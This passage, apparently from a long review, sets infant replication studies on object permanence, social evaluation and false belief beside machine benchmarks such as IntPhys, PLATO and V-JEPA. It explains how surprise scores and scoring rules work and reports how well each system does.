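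One explanation of such failures in young infants, proposed by Bower, is that they can't organise the reach. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000), in *The Effects of Graded Occlusion on Manual Search and Visual Attention*, tested this by putting objects behind transparent, semi-transparent and opaque curtains for infants aged five to eight months. All the curtains called for the same movement, so if the movement were the difficulty, infants should have searched no more behind a transparent curtain than behind an opaque one. But how well the curtain hid the object made a significant difference to how much they searched. Bower's explanation is even less plausible for two-year-olds.

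A better explanation is Munakata and colleagues' theory that knowledge of a hidden object comes in degrees, and that searching requires more of it than looking. In *Familiarity Breeds Searching*, Shinskey and Munakata found that infants, who normally prefer new objects, preferred familiar ones when reaching for hidden objects. This supports the theory if infants represent familiar objects more strongly and so can more easily keep them in mind when they are out of sight. The finding would be hard to explain if infants either had object permanence or lacked it.

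The two tasks may also require different kinds of reasoning. A child who searches has to work out where the object is before seeing it, whereas an infant in a looking-time experiment sees the outcome and only has to notice that something is wrong. Margoni and colleagues call these predictive and integrative processing. They think infants can do both and may switch between them from trial to trial. They also point out that an infant can predict an event without looking ahead to where it will happen, so the lack of an anticipatory look is weak evidence that the infant made no prediction.

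The distinction fits the two-year-olds well, because they fail at the step that looking-time experiments leave out. It would not explain a similar gap in a video predictor, because its surprise score comes from comparing its prediction with what happens next.

Sceptics argue more simply that the infants never understood solidity and looked longer for some other reason. But looking and search tasks sometimes give the same result. Margoni and colleagues note that by the second year, children in both kinds of task can tell a ball from a toy duck and use the difference to count objects. Such agreement would be surprising if looking times had nothing to do with what children know. On the whole, the search results suggest that infants' knowledge of solidity is real but limited, and that a child may need years to use it for choosing where to search.

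### Helpers and hinderers

The largest failed replication concerns social preferences. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When infants could choose between these two, they preferred the helper. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people evaluate others from the first year of life.

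Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents after publishing their plan. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In a control condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, so there was nobody to help. If infants were judging the characters' social behaviour, more of them should have chosen the character that pushed uphill in the social condition than in the control.

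Lucca and colleagues found that 49.34% of infants in the social condition chose the helper, while 55.85% in the control condition chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. The researchers concluded that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

Lucca and colleagues later corrected their article's report that infants who had habituated were more likely to choose the character that pushed up. Because of how they had coded the two conditions, that result applied only to the control condition. Habituation had no reliable effect across the two conditions, so the result does not show that infants who had paid enough attention preferred that character. The correction did not change the study's conclusions.

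The study measured which character infants chose, usually by reaching for it, rather than how long they looked. An infant could recognise that one character was helping and still have no preference between them. The result is therefore strong evidence against the preference in this set-up, but provides little evidence about whether infants understand what the characters are trying to do.

### What toddlers expect an agent to know

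People act on their false beliefs, for example by looking for keys in a drawer after someone else has moved them. Children usually begin to pass verbal tests of whether they understand this at about four. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds seemed to understand it. The children watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes in front of a person. The person turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene. When the person turned back, the children tended to look first towards where she would reach if she thought the ball was still in its box. This method, called anticipatory looking, records where children look before the person acts.

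Several later attempts failed to reproduce the result. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), which involved two of the original researchers, was one of them. It concluded that the task does not reliably get children to predict actions and so cannot measure whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs. They may still have this ability, but as the researchers wrote, an important piece of evidence for it can no longer be relied on.

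Even a child who passes some of these tasks may not be thinking about beliefs. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that a child could pass by tracking only whether someone knows a fact, which is simpler because the child doesn't have to represent someone else's false view of the world.

ManyBabies therefore began its second project with the simpler distinction. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In a game of hide-and-seek, an agent either knew or did not know where its target was. Participants who took the agent's knowledge into account should have looked ahead to the target's hiding place when the agent knew, and shown no preference when it did not.

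The adults did this, but the toddlers did not. Lucie Zimmer, who worked on the project, reports in a doctoral dissertation that the toddlers looked towards the correct place when the agent knew where to go, and did so even more when it didn't. Perhaps they were looking where they themselves knew the target was, whatever the agent knew. Zimmer suggests that the task may have been too demanding, or that differences in timing between the two conditions may have affected the result, and notes that other kinds of experiment have found toddlers responding to what people know. The study is weak evidence that toddlers can't distinguish knowledge from ignorance, but it does undermine the claim that they spontaneously use this distinction to anticipate what someone will do.

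The study also found clear evidence that toddlers looked ahead to the agent's goal in the warm-up trials, where both the agent and the viewer could work out where the target was. Earlier researchers had struggled to get children to anticipate anything at that stage. The toddlers are unlikely to have been following a habitual path instead of a goal, because the researchers varied both the agent's starting point and the goal's location.

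Looking-time experiments remain the better evidence for an early understanding of false beliefs. Margoni and colleagues report that one such experiment gave similar results with young children in the United States, a Salar community in north-west China and a Shuar community in Ecuador. But no comparable large-scale study has tested these experiments, and the failure to replicate anticipatory-looking results has removed a second, independent line of evidence.

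These failures weaken the view that infants understand agents in terms of knowledge and belief much more than they weaken the narrower claim that infants expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. Kunin and colleagues, whose collection includes Liu and Spelke's experiments on efficiency and many experiments on goals, found no reliable difference in effect size between studies of agents and studies of physical objects.

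The table below sorts the main findings by how well they have held up. Those in the last group have support from individual laboratories, but not from a large multi-laboratory study.

| Finding | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Infants look longer at unexpected events, on average | Well replicated | 62 of 76 studies pooled by Kunin and colleagues |
| Infants expect agents to pursue goals, and to do so efficiently | Well replicated, mostly in small studies | Kunin and colleagues' collection, though Stojnić and colleagues report null results on four agent tasks |
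| Toddlers look ahead to an agent's goal | Well replicated | Schuwerk and colleagues; Zimmer |
| The rotating screen shows object permanence | Mixed | Baillargeon's controls support it; Bogartz and colleagues and Cashon and Cohen dispute it |
| Young children know that objects are solid | Mixed | Infants pass looking-time tests; two-year-olds fail Hood and colleagues' search tasks |
| Infants choose helpers over hinderers in the hill experiment | Not replicated | Lucca and colleagues, 567 infants |
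| Two-year-olds anticipate actions based on false beliefs | Not replicated | The two-laboratory study of 2021 and other attempts |
| Toddlers anticipate differently for knowing and ignorant agents | Not found | Schuwerk and colleagues, 521 toddlers |
| Infants see a partly hidden moving rod as one object | Never tested at scale | Kellman and Spelke |
| Infants use movement to count objects | Never tested at scale | Xu and Carey |
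| Infants show surprise when people act against their false beliefs | Never tested at scale | Looking-time experiments reviewed by Margoni and colleagues |

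## How surprise is measured in machines, and the first benchmarks

Researchers who run violation-of-expectation tests on neural networks need a substitute for infants' looking time, and most use prediction error. They give the network the start of a video, have it predict what comes next, and measure how far the prediction is from what follows. This number is called the surprise score, though the name doesn't imply that the network feels anything. A higher score for an impossible event than for a matching possible one counts as the equivalent of a longer look.

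In some ways the score is easier to work with than looking time. A trained network can give the same video the same score every time. It doesn't tire, and one test video need not affect its response to the next, so researchers don't have to vary the order of events or exclude fussy infants. The hard part is making sure that only the impossible event could have raised the score.

### From prediction error to a score

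The general formula is:

S = d(p(context), target)

The context is the part of the video that the network has received, and p(context) is its prediction of what follows. The target is what did follow, and d measures the distance between the two. The target is the pixels of the later frames if the network predicts pixels, or, if it uses latent prediction, a summary of those frames produced by an encoder, another part of the system. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, calculate d by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers. In an invented example with far fewer numbers than a real summary, if the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.3, 0.5), S is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

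Garrido and colleagues calculate S many times for each video. They typically use a window of 16 frames, with the first few as context and the rest as the target, and slide it along two frames at a time until the video ends. The scores form a curve that should rise when the impossible event comes into view.

To score a whole video, Garrido and colleagues take the mean or the maximum of the model's surprise over time. They found that the mean worked better for comparing matched videos. It includes errors unrelated to the event being tested, such as those from a complicated background, but these largely cancel out if the two videos match in every other way. The maximum depends only on the most surprising moment, and it worked better for judging videos one at a time. But ordinary events can also cause a spike in surprise, such as an object entering from outside the frame, which no network could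 foresee. On one benchmark, the researchers reduced such spikes by trying several context lengths at each starting point and keeping the lowest score.

The length of the context matters too, because a network can't use what happened before its context began. On other benchmarks, Garrido and colleagues chose the length that gave the best result for each principle, partly because they had no separate videos for choosing it. As they note, nobody tells an infant which principle an experiment is about. These results show the best a network can do, and it may do worse with a single context length for all the tests.

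### Matched sets of four videos

A surprise score means little by itself. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, point out that a network could predict correctly where objects will go but still have a large error because it got their colours or textures wrong. They therefore built IntPhys, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) with videos in matched sets of four.

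In one kind of set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects, hides them completely, and comes down again to reveal one or two objects. Combining the two beginnings with the two endings gives four videos:

| | One object at the end | Two objects at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One object at the start | Possible | Impossible |
| Two objects at the start | Impossible | Possible |

Each ending is possible after one beginning and impossible after the other. If a network has larger errors whenever a video ends with two objects, the scores of one possible video and one impossible video both rise, so on average this gives no advantage. The two possible videos also contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, so no single frame can reveal which videos are possible. The network has to relate what happened before the screen blocked the view to what happened afterward.

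The same design works for other principles. In *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, Weihs and Kembhavi describe a test of gravity in which a person drops a ball into a cup with either a solid bottom or no bottom. The ball then either stays in the cup or falls through. Falling through is possible only if the cup has no bottom, so a network that simply has larger errors for falling objects gains no advantage on the test.

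A network can still take shortcuts. If an object vanishes in full view, the network can detect the jump between neighbouring frames without remembering anything, so Riochet and colleagues report results for visible and hidden changes separately. A network could also compare only the start and end of a video, so some IntPhys videos contain two violations that cancel out, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen and is back by the end.

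### Three scoring rules

Researchers score these sets in several ways, and the same surprise scores can look excellent under one rule and hopeless under another. The scores below are invented:

| Video | Type | Invented surprise score |
|---|---|---|
| One object, then one | Possible | 3 |
| One object, then two | Impossible | 5 |
| Two objects, then two | Possible | 6 |
| Two objects, then one | Impossible | 8 |

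This network has higher scores for videos that start with two objects, perhaps because there is more to predict.

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of matched pairs in which the impossible video has the higher score. If the videos in each pair share a beginning, the network gets both pairs right (5 against 3, and 8 against 6), so its accuracy is 100%. If they share an ending instead, it gets one pair right (8 against 3) and one wrong (5 against 6). IntPhys avoids this ambiguity by comparing totals for the whole set. Here the impossible videos total 13 and the possible ones 9, so the set counts as correct. A network with random scores would get 50% under any of these versions.

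**A fixed threshold** labels every video that scores above a single cut-off as impossible. A cut-off of 4 gets three of the four videos right but wrongly labels the possible video with a score of 6 as impossible. No cut-off gets all four right, because that video scores higher than an impossible one. This rule is closer to everyday life, where events don't come in matched sets. IntPhys includes a related measure that covers all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a random impossible video from the whole collection has a higher surprise score than a random possible one. For the four invented scores it is 75%, because the impossible video has the higher score in three of the four possible comparisons. Chance is again 50%.

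**The strict rule** counts a set as correct only if both impossible videos score higher than both possible ones. The invented set fails because one impossible video scores 5 and one possible video scores 6. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with videos from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder successor to IntPhys.

Chance under the strict rule is 1 in 6, or about 17%, much lower than 50%. A set of four videos is correct only if the two impossible videos get the two highest scores. If the scores are random and there are no ties, the impossible videos are equally likely to occupy any of the six possible pairs of ranks (4 × 3 ÷ 2), and only one of those pairs is the top two.

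Punzo and colleagues got results in this range in a control experiment, where they trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels so there was nothing real to learn. The classifiers got 44% to 52% of individual clips right, but only 8% to 20% of sets under the strict rule. A strict score of 40% would therefore be well above chance, though it would be poor for pairwise accuracy.

### Two studies from 2018

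*Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018), by Luis Piloto and colleagues, used a different surprise score. Before each frame, their network produced a probability distribution over possible descriptions of what the frame would contain, then revised it once the frame arrived. The surprise score was the size of this revision, measured with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers chose it because earlier work had found that it predicts how long people look at something.

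The simulated videos tested five principles: object permanence, continuity, solidity, the constancy of an object's features, and containment (an object inside a container moves with it). For each principle, the network trained on 100,000 ordinary examples and 100,000 control videos that resembled the impossible events but broke no rules. In the impossible continuity video, for example, a ball rolled behind one pillar and came out from behind another without crossing the gap. In the matching control videos, a large block filled the gap, so the ball was visible in the same places. If the network had learned only where balls usually appear, the impossible video should not have raised its surprise score.

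Networks trained on one principle at a time had higher average scores for impossible events than for possible ones on all five principles. A single network trained on everything succeeded on all but containment. When a falling plank covered a cube and the cube vanished, this network's predicted frames still showed the plank resting on the cube.

However, the study measured success mainly by whether the average difference was statistically significant. With 8,000 pairs of test videos, even a tiny difference can be significant. When the researchers added a third pillar to the continuity test, the difference was significant but only about 0.06 standard deviations, so the network must have got many individual pairs wrong. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations when objects changed position behind a screen, even with more objects than in training. The training videos also closely resembled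 the tests, so the network may have learned about planks and pillars without learning anything as general as object permanence.

IntPhys, which appeared the same year, was harder. Its training set had 15,000 videos, about 21 hours, of objects moving and colliding in possible ways. The test set had 3,600 videos for each of three principles: object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. Riochet and colleagues first tried to predict pixels, but their networks could not produce convincing motion, so they switched to predicting a simplified picture that marked each area as background, screen or object.

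The table gives error rates for one of their networks and for adults, who rated single videos on a six-point scale. Chance is 50% in every column.

| Principle and type of change | Network, comparing within sets | Network, comparing across all videos | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence, visible | 7% | 37% | 18% |
| Object permanence, hidden | 52% | 50% | 30% |
| Shape constancy, visible | 11% | 43% | 22% |
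| Shape constancy, hidden | 52% | 50% | 30% |
| Continuity, visible | 32% | 46% | 28% |
| Continuity, hidden | 51% | 50% | 47% |

The network did well within sets when the change was visible, but no better than guessing when a screen hid it. Predicting 35 frames ahead, instead of five as in an early version, did not help, although limited memory had seemed a likely cause. Five frames last only a third of a second, and most screens stayed up for longer. The network had probably learned what objects look like from one moment to the next, but there is no sign that it kept track of them behind a screen.

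The adults judged videos individually, so the fairest comparison is with the column for all videos. The adults did better there, but they were close to chance on videos with hidden changes in continuity, so failure on those videos is weak evidence that a machine lacks ordinary human concepts.

*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, a 2023 survey, found that IntPhys was widely cited but that the literature contained only two proposed solutions. By 2025, the video predictor V-JEPA had done well enough on IntPhys that researchers needed harder tests.

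### Building objects in

One response to such failures was to give a machine objects from the start. Kevin Smith, Spelke and colleagues did this in 2019 with a system called ADEPT, which resembles the video-game physics engine that Spelke favours as a model of the infant's object system. Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories*, describe it as combining probabilistic simulation with particle filtering, a method for keeping track of things that are partly hidden. In outline, it works like this:

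1. The system converts each frame into a rough description of the objects and their positions.
2. It keeps many slightly different guesses, called particles, about the whole scene, including objects behind screens.
3. A physics simulator moves every guess forward by one step, with some random variation.
4. The system compares the guesses with the next frame, drops those that fit badly, and copies those that fit well. If even the best guesses fit badly, surprise is high.

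ADEPT's test set had 1,512 videos, and the model's surprise scores resembled adults' judgements of what was surprising and when. ADEPT therefore shows how a system with a built-in concept of objects could produce human-like reactions. It can't show that a machine could learn object permanence, because its programmers built that in.

PLATO, a 2022 model from the group behind the 2018 study, learns its physics but relies heavily on masks supplied with the dataset, which show which pixels in each frame belong to which object. One network compresses each object's pixels into a code of 16 numbers, for up to eight objects. Another predicts each object's next code from its history and its interactions with the other objects. PLATO then turns the predicted codes back into an image, and the surprise score is the sum of squared pixel errors over the whole video.

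The training set contained 300,000 two-second videos of objects rolling, falling, colliding and landing in containers, but it included none of the events in the tests. The developers also improved on the four-video design by joining the pieces of each impossible video so that every pair of neighbouring frames also occurred in a possible video. A network therefore could not succeed by spotting a sudden jump.

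They compared PLATO with a network that described the whole scene in a single code of 128 numbers, the same total as eight codes of 16. This network had about four million more adjustable parameters for predicting what would happen next. The accuracies below are averages over five training runs, and chance is 50%:

| Principle | PLATO | Network without separate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
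| Direction of a bounce | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object permanence | 68% | 51% |
| Constancy of features | 66% | 49% |

PLATO scored above chance on all five principles. The other network scored reliably above chance only on continuity, because its results for bounces varied too much between runs.

The comparison shows that representing objects helped, but not why, since PLATO had both separate codes and masks and the other network had neither. Masks alone are probably not enough, because the IntPhys network learned from simpler masks and still failed when a screen hid the change. Separate codes are not enough either, because PLATO showed no effect when its developers left the prediction network untrained.

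The developers suggest that separate codes help a network apply what it has learned to new situations. In preliminary trials, PLATO's advantage was smaller when the training videos looked more like the tests. The close similarity between training and test videos in 2018 may also explain why a general-purpose network succeeded then.

The masks gave PLATO each object's outline and listed the objects in the same order in every frame, so PLATO never had to work out whether an object that came out from behind a screen was the one that had gone in. In IntPhys, by contrast, the order of the masks changes at random from frame to frame, because Riochet and colleagues consider matching objects over time to be part of the problem of object permanence. PLATO's results are therefore evidence that a network can learn how objects behave when it is given each object's outline and identity, but not that it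 can discover objects for itself.

PLATO's developers also report an average accuracy of 75% after training on 50,000 videos, or 28 hours of footage. Only the network that predicts movement was limited to this smaller set. The network that encodes objects had already trained on frames from all 300,000 videos.

PLATO transferred to some of ADEPT's videos without further training, although they included unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins. Its accuracy was 79% and 97% on two versions of Baillargeon's rotating-screen experiment, and 76% on a test in which a ball seemed to pass through a wall. For two of these three tests, the developers had to put the masks in a consistent order.

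Dasgupta and colleagues, who include Baillargeon, built more specific psychological ideas into their system. Their dataset has 25,000 pairs of videos of support, occlusion, containment, collisions and barriers. It labels relevant features, such as an object's height, and rules, such as whether the object is taller than its container. The system estimates the features and uses the rules to predict the outcome. It also learns which features are irrelevant to each kind of event, much as Baillargeon thinks infants do. But the researchers supply the correct description of the actual outcome for comparison, so the system doesn't have to recognise it. The test therefore measures prediction from known features more than the ability to notice an impossible event.

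### Real scenes and yes-or-no questions

The InfLevel benchmark used films of real people and objects instead of simulations. In *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI*, Weihs, Yuile and colleagues (2022), again including Baillargeon, used it to test continuity, solidity and gravity. Across 60 experiments, several popular systems for understanding images and video performed at or near chance on all three principles. Weihs and Kembhavi, of the Allen Institute for AI, report that some systems often had lower surprise scores for the impossible event than for the possible one.

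The results were consistent across systems and ways of measuring surprise, so one bad choice of score is unlikely to explain them. Limited memory is a more plausible explanation. In the tests of solidity and gravity, an earlier part of the film shows what the objects are like, for instance whether the cup has a bottom. Garrido and colleagues point out that a system that can't take this part into account can't tell which outcome is possible. Failure on these tests could therefore reflect limited memory rather than a lack of any expectations about solidity or gravity.

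In *GRASP*, Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023) replaced the surprise score with a question. They showed multimodal language models a simulated video and asked whether, for example, a ball's path was plausible, with "yes" or "no" as the only valid answers. The benchmark has 16 tests covering eight concepts, each with 128 plausible and 128 implausible videos. People were right about 80% of the time, while all seven models were at or below 50%. Some fell below chance because they gave answers other than yes or no.

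GRASP also includes simpler questions about what is in the video, and the models' answers make their failure weaker evidence that they don't understand physics. The models could often name an object's colour, but when asked which of four directions a ball was rolling in, they did about as well as guessing or worse. A model that can't tell which way a ball is moving can hardly judge whether its path is possible. To separate poor vision from poor physical reasoning, Jassim and colleagues described the events in words instead. The three models that could take text alone scored between 50% and 54%, so poor vision was not their only difficulty. GPT-4, a much larger language model, scored 75%.

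Later researchers also used GRASP's videos with surprise scores, although Jassim and colleagues had not designed them for that. When Garrido and colleagues tried this with untrained networks, the networks picked out the impossible video in 58% of pairs on the tests of support. The videos' appearance evidently contained some clue to which one was impossible.

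## Tests of general-purpose video predictors

Unlike ADEPT and PLATO, Meta's video predictor V-JEPA has no help with objects. It learns from ordinary videos of people doing things such as cooking and playing sport. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues tested it on IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel, benchmarks on which general-purpose systems had mostly performed close to chance.

### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA consists of two encoders, which turn video into representations, and a predictor. Each training step goes like this:

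1. The training program takes a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and cuts it into small patches.
2. It hides large blocks of the picture, covering the same areas from the first frame to the last.
3. The first encoder turns the visible patches into a representation, and the predictor uses this to predict the representation of the hidden patches.
4. The second encoder receives the whole clip and produces the actual representation of the hidden patches.
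5. The program adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers, then adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce this error.
6. It moves the second encoder's parameters a little towards those of the first.

In latent prediction, a program that adjusted both encoders to reduce the error could bring it to zero by giving every clip the same representation. The last step helps to prevent this by making the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first.

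V-JEPA's training hides the same areas throughout a clip, so it never involves predicting the future. To test the model, Garrido and colleagues hid the later frames instead and used the error measure from training as a surprise score. They did not train it further on the benchmarks.

### Results on the early benchmarks

V-JEPA's surprise score was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. The IntPhys figure comes from a public set of 360 videos, while the other two benchmarks have about 4,000 videos each.

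Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 untrained networks with V-JEPA's design but random parameters. These networks have learned no physics, but their surprise scores may still respond to crude differences between two videos, such as how much the picture changes. Their accuracy is therefore a better baseline than the 50% expected by chance. V-JEPA was the only system that clearly beat the untrained networks on all three benchmarks.

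The other systems were VideoMAEv2, which predicts hidden pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues showed the language models both videos in a pair, told them that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which. Qwen2-VL often assigned almost equal probabilities to the two answers. Gemini did not choose one in 10% to 15% of cases, for example answering that both were plausible. The researchers counted these responses as errors.

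Garrido and colleagues credit V-JEPA's success to latent prediction, but VideoMAEv2 was also trained on different videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In the later paper *IntPhys 2*, Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta tested Cosmos, a video generator that predicts compressed codes and then decodes them into pixels. On the original IntPhys, Cosmos scored about 85% when they compared the predicted codes with the actual ones, but no better than chance when they decoded the same predictions and compared pixels. The way researchers measure error can therefore affect a score as much as what the network has learned, so VideoMAEv2's low score is weak evidence that it learned nothing about objects.

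All these scores also benefit from using the best context length for each principle. With one length for all principles, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance. The best single length was two frames, from which V-JEPA predicted the next 14. On IntPhys, two frames cover about a quarter of a second. The researchers suggest that V-JEPA may be better at predicting far ahead from frames that show a ball than at retaining information about a ball that has already gone out of sight.

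### Results by principle

To compare principles, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos. Its average accuracies were as follows:

| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | Constancy of shape | 84% | 52% |
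| GRASP | Support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 71% | 54% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65% | 55% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62% | 54% |
| GRASP | Constancy of colour, solidity, collision | No significant gain | |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72% | 53% |
| InfLevel | Gravity, solidity | No significant gain | |

V-JEPA has a small but reliable gain on inertia and none on solidity, whereas researchers have found that infants are sensitive to solidity early on but not to inertia even at six months. The infant and machine tests used different events, which may partly explain this difference, but the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that V-JEPA has acquired the infant's object system as a whole.

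V-JEPA's failure on solidity is more informative on GRASP than on InfLevel, where its context is too short to include the part of the film that shows what the objects are like. Garrido and colleagues tried to get around this by relabelling the InfLevel videos as if every container were intact. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks. In the gravity test, for example, the video relabelled as impossible showed an object falling through a cup and bouncing on the table, which is harder to predict with or without knowledge of cups.

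The researchers offer several explanations for V-JEPA's difficulty with solidity and collisions. Objects may not interact often enough in its training videos, or it may receive too few frames per second to follow an interaction. They also suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact, which is close to Piaget's view of infants.

### Training data, masking and size

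Garrido and colleagues then varied the training and measured the effect with IntPhys. The choice of videos had a large effect. A V-JEPA trained only on Something-Something, a collection of short clips of hand movements such as uncovering or throwing something, scored close to chance. Training on Kinetics, which shows activities such as kayaking, gave better results, and training on the instructional videos in HowTo100M gave the best.

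HowTo100M is also much larger, with about 15 years of video against three months for the other two datasets combined, so the researchers trained V-JEPA on parts of it. With a random 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours, V-JEPA still got more than 70% of pairs right on every principle in IntPhys. It did less well when trained on only a short stretch from the middle of every video. Having clips long enough to include varied movement was apparently more important than having a wide variety of scenes.

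Training on 128 hours of video is less like an infant's experience than it sounds, because the researchers kept total training fixed at about 30 years' worth of viewing. V-JEPA therefore went through the collection roughly 2,000 times. The result shows that the model doesn't need a huge variety of videos, but not that it learns quickly.

The masking method made less difference. Hiding a random 90% of patches instead of large blocks lowered accuracy on IntPhys by about five points, whereas the same change lowers V-JEPA's accuracy at recognising actions by about 20 points. Hiding the last quarter of each clip as well as the blocks seemed to make the results slightly worse, even though it trained V-JEPA to predict the future. Larger networks tended to do better, but one with 115 million parameters, small by current standards, still scored over 85%.

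From these results, Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can come to understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. The evidence supports this conclusion for permanence and continuity over short intervals, since no part of V-JEPA represents objects by design, but it doesn't support it for solidity. It also doesn't show how infants acquire these principles, because the fact that one system can learn without built-in concepts isn't evidence that infants do.

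### Comparison with human errors

Garrido and colleagues used the private test set of IntPhys, which has 3,600 videos for each principle, to compare V-JEPA with the adults whom Riochet and colleagues had tested. The largest V-JEPA model made errors on fewer than 1% of matched pairs of videos, even when a screen hid the change. Judging videos one at a time was much harder. The table gives error rates for single videos, based on the highest surprise score in each. Chance is again 50%.

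| Principle and type of change | Largest V-JEPA | Smaller V-JEPA | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence, visible | 8% | 26% | 18% |
| Object permanence, hidden | 28% | 48% | 30% |
| Constancy of shape, visible | 12% | 30% | 22% |
| Constancy of shape, hidden | 30% | 48% | 30% |
| Continuity, visible | 8% | 26% | 28% |
| Continuity, hidden | 44% | 49% | 47% |

The largest V-JEPA did at least as well as the adults in every row. Garrido and colleagues also point out that the model and the adults had difficulty with the same hidden changes. But the comparison covers only three kinds of hidden change, and both may have had difficulty with continuity just because those videos are hard to make out. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that V-JEPA and people judge the videos in the same way.

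The smaller V-JEPA scored close to chance on single videos with hidden changes, but it picked out the impossible video in at least 96% of the matched pairs. On the public IntPhys videos, a violation of object permanence raised V-JEPA's average surprise score from about 0.56 by about 0.008, a smaller change than the differences between ordinary videos' scores. A small, consistent rise is enough to identify the impossible video in a matched pair, but it is easily lost when a video is scored alone.

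### A harder benchmark

Meta released *IntPhys 2* in June 2025. The benchmark has 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long, made with software for making realistic video games. It keeps the original's matched sets of four videos and tests permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (the principle that objects keep their shape and appearance).

Something blocks the view in every test, usually for longer than in the earlier benchmarks. In some videos, the camera points into a box, turns away and turns back, or it passes behind a wall, much as people lose sight of things when they move their heads. In others, the camera stays still while a cup, a rising cloth or a hot-air balloon gets in the way. The main set of 1,012 videos has three levels of difficulty, from coloured balls and cubes on a tiled floor to objects such as suitcases in cluttered surroundings. Meta keeps the answers secret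 for a held-out set of 344 videos.

To measure human performance, Bordes and colleagues first showed each participant ten videos of possible events to familiarize them with the simulation. Participants then rated up to 96 videos on a four-point scale from completely implausible to very plausible. Three people rated each video, and the majority decided the answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The four language models judged one video at a time, and the four predictive systems compared matched pairs. Chance is 50% throughout.

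| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 49.1 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 46.0 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos | 46.0 | 52.0 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
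| V-JEPA | 52.0 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| Humans | 96.2 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |

Humans scored about 96% on the main set, and no system reached 60%. Bordes and colleagues ran most of the systems about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result in each column, which inflates scores even when a system is only guessing. They ran the systems on the held-out set only once. V-JEPA 2's score there amounts to 97 of 172 pairs correct, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in 20.

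Taking a majority vote also raised the human score by removing many individual mistakes, and showing each participant all four videos of a scene may have made the odd ones easier to notice. But these advantages are small compared with a gap of almost 40 points, especially since the best predictive systems had the easier task of comparing matched pairs.

The language models were also unreliable in ways unrelated to physics. Their scores changed with the wording of the question, and most did worse when given more frames. Some gave different answers to versions of a video that differed only in details such as the clouds.

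### Why V-JEPA's score fell

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys but 54% on its successor. Bordes and colleagues think limited memory is a major reason for the drop. V-JEPA did best with a window of 16 frames, which covers less than three seconds. In most of the new tests, by the time the object should reappear, the frames that showed it are outside this window, so V-JEPA can do no better than chance.

A longer window was not enough, however. V-JEPA 2's best score, with 48 frames (eight seconds), was only 57.5%. Bordes and colleagues also gave V-JEPA a longer context for a simple scene in which a ball rolls behind a screen, and plotted its surprise score over time. The score fell while only the screen was moving, then rose when the ball entered and picked up speed. When the ball should have reappeared, the score was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones. The researchers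 conclude that the ball was within V-JEPA's context but too far back for the model to use. V-JEPA had trained on 16-frame clips and this context had up to 20 frames, so the longer window may itself have caused some difficulty.

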